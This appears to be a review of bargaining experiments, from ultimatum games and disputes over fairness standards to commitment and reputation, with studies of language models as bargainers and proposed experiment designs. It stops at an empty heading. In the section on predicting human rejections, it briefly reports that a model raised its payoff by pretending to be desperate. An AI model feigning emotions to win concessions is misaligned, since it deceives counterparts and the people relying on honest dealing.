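
Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982, in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*. Their 21 proposers each had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. They offered a little over a third on average, and the most common offer was an equal split. Responders rejected two of the offers. When the same students played again a week later, proposers offered less and responders rejected more offers.

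*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared bargaining in the four cities. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner. By the last round, the most common offer was still half the sum in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but offers in Tokyo were somewhat lower and the most common offer in Jerusalem was 40%. Responders did not reject offers more often in the cities where offers were lower, which suggests that people in different places had different ideas of a reasonable offer.

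In each city, Roth and colleagues also ran a market in which several buyers bid for one seller's object. The price soon rose until the seller got nearly all of the gain. People therefore accepted very unequal results when no single buyer could prevent them.

In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined the results of 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the sum and responders rejected 16% of offers. Every ultimatum game is a feasible case, so the breakdown rate was 16%, whereas a theory of purely selfish players predicts zero. The rate also depends on how the experimenter asks the question, since responders rejected more when they had to state in advance which offers they would accept.

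Most of these experiments used small sums, so a responder who rejected a low offer to punish the proposer gave up little money. In the combined data, responders rejected fewer offers when the sum was larger. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues had poor villagers in northeast India divide sums of up to 20,000 rupees, or about 1,600 hours' pay. Only one of the 24 responders at the highest stakes rejected an offer, although the instructions had encouraged proposers to offer little. The 16% figure therefore probably overstates how often people would reject a large gain.

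### Refusing ten dollars and asking for six

Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth found evidence in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (1989) that rejections in the ultimatum game are not slips by people who are used to haggling and expect a second offer. Their players took turns making offers for two or three rounds, and the money shrank after each rejection. Responders rejected 16% of opening offers, and in 81% of these cases they then proposed a division that would have given them less money than they had just refused.

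Suppose 30 dollars shrinks to 12 after a rejection. A player who rejects an offer of 10 dollars and then proposes an equal split is asking for 6, so she gives up 4 dollars even if her proposal is accepted.

She may have overlooked how much the money would shrink, or she may prefer 6 dollars each to 10 for herself and 20 for the other player. Ochs and Roth favoured the second explanation and concluded that players cared about something besides their own earnings. A single counteroffer can't show which explanation is right, but the wider pattern fits a preference better than an error. People reject less often when the offer is a larger share and when rejecting costs them more, and there is no particular reason for careless mistakes to depend on the size of the share.

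The meaning of a breakdown rate depends on whether the player rejected the offer by mistake or because she preferred to. If she made a mistake, both sides lost money and gained nothing, and clearer instructions might have prevented it. If she acted on a preference, she got something she valued more than 4 dollars, so counting only money overstates her loss, though the proposer still lost money.

### The Fehr-Schmidt model

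Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) turned this preference into a formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. A player who receives x while the other receives y has the utility:

x − a(y − x) if the player is behind

x − b(x − y) if the player is ahead

Here a measures the dislike of being behind, and b the dislike of being ahead. For a purely selfish player, both are zero.

Set the sum at 1 and let the responder's share be s, which is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Rejecting gives both players nothing, which has a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts if:

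s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

s(1 + 2a) ≥ a

s ≥ a/(1 + 2a)

With a = 1, the lowest acceptable share is one third. It rises towards one half as a increases but never reaches it, so this preference, however strong it is, cannot explain why someone rejects an equal split.

The model also accounts for the strange counteroffers. With a = 1, getting 10 dollars of 30 has a utility of 10 − 10 = 0, while getting 6 dollars of 12 has a utility of 6.

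If a proposer knew the responder's value of a, he could offer the lowest acceptable share and there would be no rejections, but in practice he has to guess. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a rough distribution of a to fit earlier experiments. The last two columns below follow from that distribution and assume a proposer who cares only about money.

| a | Share of people | Lowest share accepted | Chance that this offer succeeds | Proposer's average share |
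|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 60% | 45% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% | 100% | 56% |

The proposer's best choice is to offer one third and lose one deal in ten. Offering 44% would avoid every rejection but earn him less. So some breakdowns in ultimatum games do come from private information, in this case how much the responder minds being behind. A proposer whose own b is above one half will offer an equal split anyway, because each dollar he gives up narrows the gap by two dollars.

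In the sale of the desk, a buyer with a = 1 would want at least a third of the 40-dollar surplus, so he would refuse any price above 86.67, even though his limit is 100. He can only compare his gain with the seller's if he knows that the seller would accept 60, so rejections of this kind should be rarer in negotiations where both limits are hidden.

### Outcomes or intentions

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, only the final division matters. The main rival explanation is that people punish unkind intentions. The same division can look kind or unkind depending on what else the proposer could have offered.

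Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). Proposers chose between two divisions of ten points. One option was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the other varied.

| The proposer's other option (proposer–responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| None (both options were 8–2) | 18% |
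| 10–0 | 9% |

The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts the same rejection rate in every row, because the responder faces the same 8–2 division. Intentions clearly matter, but 18% of responders still rejected 8–2 when the proposer had no choice, so dislike of the outcome seems to matter too.

*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) adds a third motive, moral reasoning about how one ought to act in either role. Participants played both proposer and responder. The proposer could choose an equal split of 100 points or an unequal one, ranging from 60–40 to 85–15, and a rejection left both players with 10. People tended to reject offers lower than those they would have made themselves, and both moral reasoning and concern about how the points were divided helped explain rejections.

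An experimenter could use the same designs on language models. If a model has picked up the human pattern, it should reject an 8–2 offer more often when the proposer could have offered an equal split than when the proposer had no alternative. A model that merely associates low offers with rejection would reject the offer equally often in both cases.

### Language models as proposers

Many models make offers close to the human average. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Most games in the study lasted ten rounds, so models may have made generous offers partly to secure later deals. The strongest models played only against simple programmed opponents, with one trial for each. Affonso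 gives no rejection rates for the ultimatum game.

Models whose average offer resembles people's may still bargain differently. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), model agents with assigned personal profiles offered 41% on average in a single-round game. When 300 pairs of these agents played ten rounds, the average offer fell from 40% to 27%. The rejection rate peaked at 19% in the seventh round and then dropped to about 2%, so responders were accepting much lower offers by the end than at the start. The paper describes this as consistent with repeated games among people. But in the four-city experiment, people's most common offers were still 40% or more in the tenth round, although those players changed partners each round.

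Smaller models vary more in their offers. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Their average offers ranged from 20% to 60%, and only one model was within 5 percentage points of the human average of 40%.

### Language models as responders

Some models accept almost any offer. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with human players and found that all of them except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people would. The GPT model accepted an offer of one dollar in all 100 trials.

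Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found that Google's small Gemma-7B also accepted practically any positive offer. They estimated its dislike of being behind at a = 0.454, compared with roughly 0.6 to 1 for people, and concluded it had a weak aversion to unfair offers. That estimate is doubtful, because a responder with a = 0.454 should reject anything below 24%, but Gemma accepted 1 unit out of 10. The sums ranged from 2 to 10 units and offers had to be whole numbers, so the smallest positive offer was often a large share. In a game with 3 units, for example, accepting 1 is compatible with any value of a from 0 to 1. The estimate probably reflects the limited choice of offers more than any concern for fairness.

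Bin Tareaf's test of responders is more informative because it changed how many points a responder got for rejecting an offer. Each model faced a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with 20 games at each offer. A responder that rejected an offer got nothing in the standard game but 40 points in the altered game, so a responder maximizing its points in the altered game should have rejected everything below 40.

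Only one of the 12 models, R1-Distill, did this reliably. It rejected offers of 37 or less in over 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. It was also the only model trained to reason at length before answering. Two models moved their thresholds in the right direction but not to the right value, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules. This would look perfectly rational in the standard game, but under the other rules it meant taking 10 points when it could have had 40.

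Two other models, Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2, rejected nearly every offer in the standard game, including equal splits. A dislike of being behind cannot explain rejecting an equal split, so these models were not acting on a Fehr-Schmidt preference. From their overall rejection rates alone, an analyst might have concluded that they cared a great deal about fairness.

Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the standard game. In the altered game, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf suspects the model had memorised the human threshold of about a third, since published accounts of the game are common in training data. But it gave up only 7 and 3 points by accepting 33 and 37, so it may instead have responded imprecisely to the new payoff.

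R1-Distill's result fits with other evidence on reasoning. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices were consistent, for instance whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Models were more consistent when they reasoned first. When given no instructions about a goal, reasoning models chose the option with the highest expected gain. The evidence for this default comes mainly from choices between gambles and sure payments, so applying it to ultimatum offers is an extrapolation. Models without reasoning often failed basic consistency checks, so a rejection by such a model may not reflect a stable preference.

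Evidence on the strongest recent models is indirect. Erdogan and colleagues ran two-message negotiations that were in effect ultimatum games over a price. When the seller made the opening offer and knew the buyer's limit, GPT-5.1 as the buyer agreed to deals that left it almost nothing. Few human responders would accept so little when ordinary sums are at stake.

### Models as predictors of human rejections

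Two projects from 2024 moved this research from single offers to longer conversations. NegotiationArena, by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, included a version of the ultimatum game with counteroffers. Across its games, a model could raise its payoff by 20% against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. For *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues collected more than 80,000 games of bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion between 13 models. They also had people play against models, and the people did either better or worse than every model, depending on the game and their role.

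The models in both projects are long out of date, but the human decisions in GLEE are still useful. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used them in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (March 2026) to test how well language models predict people's decisions. They compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to give responses that people approve of. For each human decision, they gave a model the conversation so far and measured the probability it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject".

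In the bargaining games, where two players divided a shrinking sum, the base model's predictions correlated better with human choices than the aligned model's in 75 of the 79 usable pairs. Aligned models predicted better in the first round, by 61 to 32, but base models predicted better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Aligned models also predicted better in a separate set of one-shot games, by 57 to 14. Shapira and his co-authors suggest that alignment teaches models how people ought to behave, which helps predict simple decisions but not the retaliation and grudges that build up over several rounds.

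An ultimatum game has only one round, so these results give no reason to prefer base models for predicting how people play it. They do suggest that an aligned model could predict poorly when a person will walk out of a longer negotiation.

A correlation measures only whether a model predicts more acceptances in the cases where people accept more, so a model could score well while predicting far too few rejections. Accurate predictions also don't show how a model itself would play, since one that accepts every offer might still predict human rejections well.

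### When a rejection is a mistake

Albayaydh and Zhao write that models generally reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers. There are exceptions, such as the GPT model that accepted one dollar 100 times, but the prompt still matters when interpreting a rejection.

If the prompt tells an agent only to maximise its money in a single negotiation, rejecting a positive final offer is a mistake. A person might reject the same offer, but a person is free to care about fairness, while the agent was given only one goal. The breakdown is inefficient by the assigned payoffs, and no hidden preference of the owner justifies it.

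A rejection is harder to call an error when the prompt mentions no goal. Tak and colleagues point out that a rejection can be rational if utility includes fairness, and the owner of an agent may want it to refuse insulting terms. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people considered it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. The rejection still loses money, so it counts towards the breakdown rate. But an experimenter should call it an error only if she told the agent what to value. She could also state a value of *a* in the prompt, calculate the lowest acceptable share, and count only rejections of larger shares as mistakes.

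Accepting a tiny offer is the correct answer to the money-only prompt and gives full efficiency, but it is a poor result for the agent's owner. If a seller knows that the buyer's agent will accept any gain, she can charge 99 dollars for the desk and leave the buyer with a gain of 1 dollar. An agent known to insist on a third of the surplus would gain about 13 dollars from the same seller. Over many negotiations, its owner could earn more even if a few deals failed. This depends on sellers knowing the threshold in advance, because rejecting a final offer from a stranger only loses money.

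An owner who says "maximise my money" may want different behaviour depending on whether other people can learn how the agent bargains. An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by stating that the negotiation will not be repeated and nobody will see the result. She should also include some games in which rejecting the offer pays more than accepting it, as Bin Tareaf did. Without such games, she can't distinguish an agent that accepts a small gain because it is better than nothing from one that accepts every offer.

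## Disagreement about what is fair

Two people who both want a fair deal can still fail to reach one, because there is often more than one fair way to divide something. To an observer, the failure looks like one side rejecting a low offer, though neither side thinks it is asking for too much.

### Equal chances or equal money

Suppose two people have to divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. The prize is $20 for one person and $5 for the other. If they don't agree on how to divide the tickets, neither wins anything.

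| Division | Tickets for the $20 player | Tickets for the $5 player | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 50 | 50 | $10 and $2.50 |
| Equal money | 20 | 80 | $4 each |

Each player can defend one of these divisions as fair, and each prefers the one that gives him 30 more tickets.

Both players do better under either division than with no deal, so every case is feasible. Measuring efficiency in money would be misleading here, because the equal-chances agreement is worth $12.50 to the two players together and the equal-money agreement only $8, although neither leaves any tickets unused. The breakdown rate does not depend on which standard the players choose.

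Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf introduced this kind of game in 1979 to test theories of bargaining that depend on how much risk each player will tolerate. Because there are only two possible results, a player always wants more tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. The theories therefore treat the two players as identical and predict an equal division of tickets, whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

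### What the lottery-ticket experiments found

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, review the 1979 results. Players exchanged messages anonymously through computer terminals. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, so equal money required dividing the tickets 75 to 25. The eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets on average. That average is a little misleading, because agreements between players with unequal prizes tended to cluster around the two fair divisions, equal tickets and equal money (Roth, 1986, *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*).

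An earlier experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen shows that people can easily settle on one standard. Ten pairs sat at a table and divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player who got one cent per chip and 20 to the other, so both earned 40 cents. Roth and Malouf suggest that the results may have been so uniform because the players met face to face.

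The standard also has to be meaningful to the players. In 1981, Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan stated the prizes in chips that players could exchange for money. Some players knew how many chips their opponent could win, but not what those chips were worth. A player who could win fewer chips could have demanded more tickets on the same grounds as a player with a smaller cash prize. But *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that players agreed to divide the tickets almost equally. Evidently, people accepted a difference in money, but not a difference in chips, as a reason to compensate the player with the smaller prize.

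In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) then used prizes of $20 and $5. Every player knew his own prize, and they varied who also knew the opponent's. In half of the pairs, the instructions made it common knowledge who knew both prizes, so each player knew what the other knew, knew that the other knew this, and so on. In the remaining pairs, players learned only that the opponent might or might not know their prize. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the breakdown rates.

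| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The terms of agreement depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew the other player's prize. Agreements clustered around 50–50 when he did not know it, and a second cluster appeared around the equal-money division when he did.

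By contrast, a second standard of fairness had little effect on breakdowns unless the players were unsure what the other side knew. With common knowledge, the simple average of the breakdown rates was 17% in the two conditions where the $5 player knew only his own prize and 18% in the two where he knew both. Without common knowledge, the average rose from about 13% to 30%.

In the worst condition, the $5 player knows that the other prize is larger and asks for more tickets to make up for it. The $20 player can't check that his opponent's prize is only $5, so he is sceptical. The $5 player doesn't know that this scepticism is honest and may take it for a bargaining trick, so each has a reason to hold out.

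In the conditions without common knowledge, Roth found that $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms but reached fewer deals. These effects cancelled out, so holding out did not hurt the $5 players as a group, but it left the $20 players worse off.

### Fairness as a way to coordinate

Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, argues that these players mostly used fairness strategically, rather than caring about it and disagreeing about what it required. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, he usually kept his own prize secret, which left 50–50 as the only standard that both could apply. Someone who simply wanted a fair result would have revealed the larger prize. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most accepted 50–50 anyway.

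On this view, a standard of fairness helps two people settle on one of many possible deals. If each expects the other to insist on 50–50, neither gains by demanding more. When two standards are plausible, each person has to guess whether the other will insist or give way.

A simplified calculation shows how often such guesses might fail. Suppose each player privately chooses the lowest number of tickets he will accept. The $5 player chooses 80 or 50, and the $20 player chooses 50 or 20. If the two numbers add up to more than 100, there is no deal. Otherwise, each player gets the number he chose. The $5 player can always get 50, so he is indifferent between his options if the $20 player chooses 20 with probability 5/8 (since 5/8 of 80 is 50). The $20 player can always get 20, so he is indifferent if the $5 player chooses 50 with probability 2/5. In the equilibrium where both are indifferent,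 both choose their higher number and fail to reach a deal with probability 3/8 × 3/5, or 22.5%.

That is close to the 17% and 26% that Roth and Murnighan observed when both players knew both prizes. Roth proposed an explanation of this kind in 1985, and Crawford reports that it fitted the earlier breakdown rates well. A later, larger experiment counted against it. The game also has equilibria in which one side always concedes and no deal fails, so the theory does not show that competing standards must cause breakdowns.

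Experience can determine which standard people expect. Roth and Françoise Schoumaker had players, each with a prize of $40 or $10, bargain 15 times against a computer program that the players believed was a person. For one group, the program let the $10 player have about 80% of the tickets. For another, it insisted on an equal division. The players then bargained with others from their own group and could see each other's recent results. Roth and Schoumaker found that groups with different expectations later obtained different payoffs, and that each set of expectations could sustain itself. Two agents trained in different environments could likewise each have a standard that works well in its own environment but fails when they bargain with each other.

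### Self-serving judgements

People often choose the standard that favours them without noticing. In 1979, David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people what someone should earn for ten hours of work if another person had earned $25 for seven. People who imagined working the ten hours said $35.24 on average, which is almost the same hourly rate. People who imagined working the seven hours said $30.29, about halfway between equal hourly pay and equal total pay.

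Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their co-authors used a mock lawsuit to study how this bias affects bargaining. One player is a motorcyclist who sues the other, a driver, for $100,000 after an accident. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and know that the other has read them too. Each privately states what settlement would be fair and predicts what a real judge awarded, with a reward for an accurate prediction. They then have 30 minutes to settle. If they fail, the driver pays the judge's award, which was $30,560.

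Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* how the 1995 version tested whether the bias causes impasse. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the players. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, and others learned them only after reading it and making their judgements. Impasse occurred in 28% of the pairs who learned their roles first and in 6% of the others. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter after adjusting for how far apart the two players' judgements were, which suggests that the timing affected impasse by changing those judgements.

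People in a real lawsuit can't choose their roles late, so Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a more practical remedy. They told half of the pairs that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked each player in those pairs to list their own case's weaknesses before predicting the award. The 98 participants were business students whose results counted towards a course grade. Each player paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, up to $25,000.

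| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Breakdown rate | 35% | 4% |
| Gap between plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Combined legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Efficiency | 45% | 73% |

The last row is calculated from the fees. The available surplus is $50,000, which is how much a pair saves by settling in the first five minutes instead of never settling. Without the list, pairs lost more than half of this surplus, much of it through late settlements.

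In an earlier test, telling people about the bias did not help. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Listing weaknesses may work better because it makes people look at evidence they would otherwise discount. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that some students may also have taken the request as a hint to compromise.

The lawsuit does not isolate disagreement about fairness, because an optimistic plaintiff also expects more from the judge if the talks fail. This optimism alone need not prevent an early settlement. The two predictions differ by $21,783, but there is $50,000 in fees to save, so both players should still prefer a wide range of settlements to a verdict. After three failed rounds, only $20,000 in fees is left to save. That is less than the gap, so no such settlement remains if neither prediction has changed. Optimism about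 the judge could therefore explain why late talks fail, but the early failures need another cause, such as each player holding out for what he considers fair.

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a similar pattern in simulated wage talks, where larger biases predicted longer strikes. Babcock and colleagues also studied teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides disagreed about which nearby districts were fair salary comparisons, and self-serving bias was related to impasse. This evidence is weaker because negotiators may have named favourable districts as a tactic.

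### Claims that can no longer all be met

Bargainers sometimes base their standard of fairness on past events. In the experiment Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl report in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2005), participants earned claims through their performance in a quiz, but then had to bargain over a sum too small to cover those claims. The claims had no legal force, yet most settlements were compromises between an equal split and the division the claims implied.

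The Bilkent students who so often ran out of time in 90 seconds were playing a version of this game. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2015), in *Bargaining under Time Pressure*, set the old salaries at 14,000 and 7,000 points, from a budget of 21,000. A die then set the new budget at 15,000 or 27,000. If it is 15,000, there are at least three defensible divisions:

| Standard | Better performer | Other performer |
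|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Same proportions as before | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Equal cuts from the old salaries | 11,000 | 4,000 |

Opening demands were close to equal shares or the old proportions, so both sides mostly ignored equal cuts. Karagözoğlu and Kocher found that, under time pressure, pairs who agreed were more likely to use the old proportions and less likely to split equally. But few pairs failed to agree when they had ten minutes. As in the lottery-ticket games, competing standards led to breakdown mostly when combined with another factor.

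Having to earn the money first does not always cause conflict either. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, pairs bargained over a surplus they had produced together. When the task was easy and the surplus was large, every pair agreed, and most split the money equally.

### Normative disagreement between learning agents

Julian Stastny and colleagues brought this problem into AI research with *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), before researchers began to study bargaining between language models. They used agents that learn simple repeated games by trial and error. Much of the earlier work had used games with one obvious cooperative outcome, so an agent only had to learn to cooperate and to punish opponents who did not.

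Suppose two agents can cooperate in two ways. One gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. An agent that wants the largest total prefers the first, and an agent that wants equality prefers the second. If each agent treats any departure from its own standard as cheating, they will punish each other even though both are trying to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues showed that common cooperative learning methods can fail this way.

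Their remedy was to let agents accept more than one standard of fairness, which made cooperation considerably more frequent. But an opponent can exploit a flexible agent by insisting on whichever standard favors the opponent most. Two agents that both refuse to be exploited will sometimes fail to agree.

Language models can discuss which standard of fairness to use, which these agents could not do. They may still start from different standards, as the widely varying offers in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum games suggest, though an average offer is not enough to tell whether a model is following any standard.

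### Running the lawsuit on language models

The lawsuit design can test whether a model's judgement of fairness shifts in favour of the side it is assigned. In the simplest test, which requires no bargaining, an experimenter gives the same model the same case many times, as plaintiff, as defendant and with no role, and asks it to name a fair settlement and predict the award. Because the model and the case text are identical, any consistent gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's answers must come from the role. With people, the experimenter also has to average out differences in personality and experience.

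The experimenter should state in the prompt that the judgements are private and that only accuracy counts. Otherwise a model playing the plaintiff may name a high figure because it treats arguing for its client as part of the task. The experimenter should also write new cases, since the original one and its award of $30,560 may be in a model's training data.

Controlling when the model learns its role is harder than with people. A person who reads the testimony first forms an impression and can't easily undo it. A language model usually keeps the whole case in its input, so after learning its role it can go back over every page with that role in mind. Four conditions would help to separate the possible effects:

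| Condition | Order of events |
|---|---|
| Early role | Role, case, judgements, bargaining |
| Late role | Case, role, judgements, bargaining |
| Judgement first | Case, judgements, role, bargaining |
| Case removed | Case, judgements and neutral summary, role, bargaining from the summary alone |

The third condition is the closest match to the human experiment. If breakdowns become less frequent only in the fourth condition, the model was probably rereading the case in its own favour. Models can give extra weight to recent instructions, so the experimenter should repeat the role just before bargaining in every condition. After the bargaining, she should ask for the judgements again to see whether they have changed.

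The agents can then bargain as the students did. They submit sealed offers, settle at the midpoint when the offers overlap, and pay a fee after each failed round. A test of the remedy would have one group of agents list the weaknesses in their own case and another write a neutral summary of similar length. The second group is needed because an improvement might come from the extra reasoning rather than the attention to weaknesses.

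Another version should announce the judge's award before the talks begin. Both agents would then know what they would get without a deal, so optimism about the verdict could not cause a breakdown. If agents given their roles early still failed to reach a deal more often, disagreement about fairness would be a much more likely explanation. The prompt should also state that both agents know the award, since Roth and Murnighan's players failed most often when they were unsure what the other side knew.

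If learning the role early affected agents as much as it affects people (a breakdown rate of 28% against 6%), about 40 independent cases in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The same chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 2% would require nearly 600 cases in each condition. The experimenter may therefore be able to detect a bias from the gap between the two agents' judgements with far fewer cases than from the breakdown rate.

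## Firm demands and escalation

Bargainers can fail to agree even when neither cares about fairness. Each may demand a large share and hope the other will settle for the rest.

### The demand game

In John Nash's demand game, two players each write down how much of 100 dollars they want. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing. Suppose each player can demand only 40 or 60.

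It is an equilibrium for one player to demand 60 and the other 40, and it wastes nothing. But each player would rather be the one who gets 60, and they choose at the same time. As in the lottery-ticket game, there is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Demanding 40 always earns 40. Demanding 60 earns 60 unless the other player also demands 60, which happens with probability p. The two choices are equally good if:

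60(1 − p) = 40

So p is 1/3, and both players demand 60 in 1/9 of games. With possible demands of 30 and 70, the same calculation gives p = 4/7, and 16/49 of games fail.

| Possible demands | Chance that each player makes the higher one | Breakdown rate | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or 60 | 33% | 11% | $40 |
| 30 or 70 | 57% | 33% | $30 |
| 20 or 80 | 75% | 56% | $20 |
| 10 or 90 | 89% | 79% | $10 |

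Breakdowns become more common as the demands move apart because a player who would get little from the lower demand risks little by making the higher one. The breakdown rate understates the loss because players also leave money unclaimed when both make the lower demand. With demands of 30 or 70, the players lose 40% of the money on average, about 33 percentage points through breakdown and 7 through both demanding 30.

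If the players could also demand 50, they would have an obvious compromise.

### Commitment

If one player could announce a demand of 60 and make it impossible to back down, the other's best reply would be to demand 40. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that bargainers therefore try to bind themselves to their demands, for instance by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford turned this idea into a model of bargaining breakdown. Both sides try to commit themselves before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If both then find that they would lose too much, the two sides reach no deal.

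In a simplified version, each side can publicly promise to accept no less than 80 of the 100 dollars, and each promise holds with probability one half. If only one promise holds, that side gets 80 dollars and the other gets 20. If neither holds, they split the money equally. If both hold, they get nothing. The table shows one side's average earnings.

| | Other side makes no promise | Other side promises |
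|---|---|---|
| No promise | $50 | $35 |
| Promise | $65 | $37.50 |

Each side does better by promising whatever the other side does, so both promise. A quarter of the negotiations then fail, and each side averages $37.50 instead of the $50 it would have earned if neither had promised. The decision to promise doesn't depend on private information, and neither side has made a mistake. More reliable promises would not necessarily cause more breakdowns, because if promises held more than 60% of the time, a side that expected the other to promise would do better to stay flexible.

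An owner who gives an agent firm instructions and can't change them during the talks has made a commitment of this kind. But a commitment makes the other side give way only if that side knows about it, and agents normally can't see each other's prompts. So two owners who secretly give their agents firm instructions are playing the demand game.

### Why reasonable people imitate stubborn ones

A bargainer who hasn't committed to anything can still pretend to be inflexible. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) showed how the presence of some truly stubborn people can lead everyone else to act stubbornly.

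Suppose a seller and a buyer are dividing 100 dollars, which shrink by 10% each round. A few people are stubborn, which means they demand 70 dollars and never accept less. Everyone knows that such people exist, but not who they are. If reasonable people always asked for a moderate share, anyone who demanded 70 would have to be stubborn. A reasonable opponent would then give in at once, since waiting would be pointless. But then a reasonable person could get 70 just by asking for it. So in any equilibrium, reasonable people must sometimes imitate stubborn ones.

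Once they do, a demand of 70 no longer proves anything, and the other side has a reason to wait. Suppose both have demanded 70. If the seller gives in now, she gets 30. If she waits a round, the buyer may give in first, with probability p, and she gets 63. Otherwise, she gives in then and gets 27. Waiting is exactly as good as giving in if:

63p + 27(1 − p) = 30

p = 1/12

If the buyer were more likely than this to give in, the seller would wait, and if he were less likely to, she would give in immediately. In equilibrium, reasonable players on both sides therefore give in gradually. The longer a player holds out, the more likely he is to be stubborn. If one buyer in 20 is stubborn and a twelfth of the remaining buyers give in each round, all the reasonable buyers will have given in after about 34 rounds. Since waiting is no better than giving in at once, a reasonable player can expect only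 about 30 dollars, as in the demand game with demands of 30 or 70.

Abreu and Gul also show that delay and inefficiency disappear as stubborn people become very rare. One side is usually in a weaker position, for example because it is less patient, and that side then gives in almost immediately. The seller and buyer above are about equally strong, so making stubborn people rarer would not shorten their standoff.

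*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the theory in the laboratory. Players made one round of demands and, if these were incompatible, repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. The experimenters also introduced stubborn players with fixed demands. Participants imitated these players, as the theory predicts, and some asked for only as much as a stubborn opponent would leave them. But they made aggressive demands too often and held out longer than they should have.

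People should be less likely to pose as stubborn when their opponents have a good alternative to a deal. A player who can leave with a third of the money will not accept the 30% that a stubborn opponent offers, so a reasonable person gains nothing by posing as one. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested this with money that shrank by 10% a round and robot players that always demanded 70%. When people could each leave with a third of the money, they imitated the robots much less and agreed sooner.

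However, efficiency was no better than without the alternative. Some people left when they could have earned more by staying, apparently because they disliked unequal offers. Leaving in the first round gave the pair two-thirds of the money, a loss about equal to four rounds of delay.

When Heggedal and colleagues removed the robots, the alternative no longer affected imitation, even though some human players were stubborn themselves. Participants evidently needed a shared idea of what a stubborn player would demand. Anyone who repeats the experiment with language models should therefore tell the agents how many opponents are stubborn and what those opponents demand.

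### Unequal power

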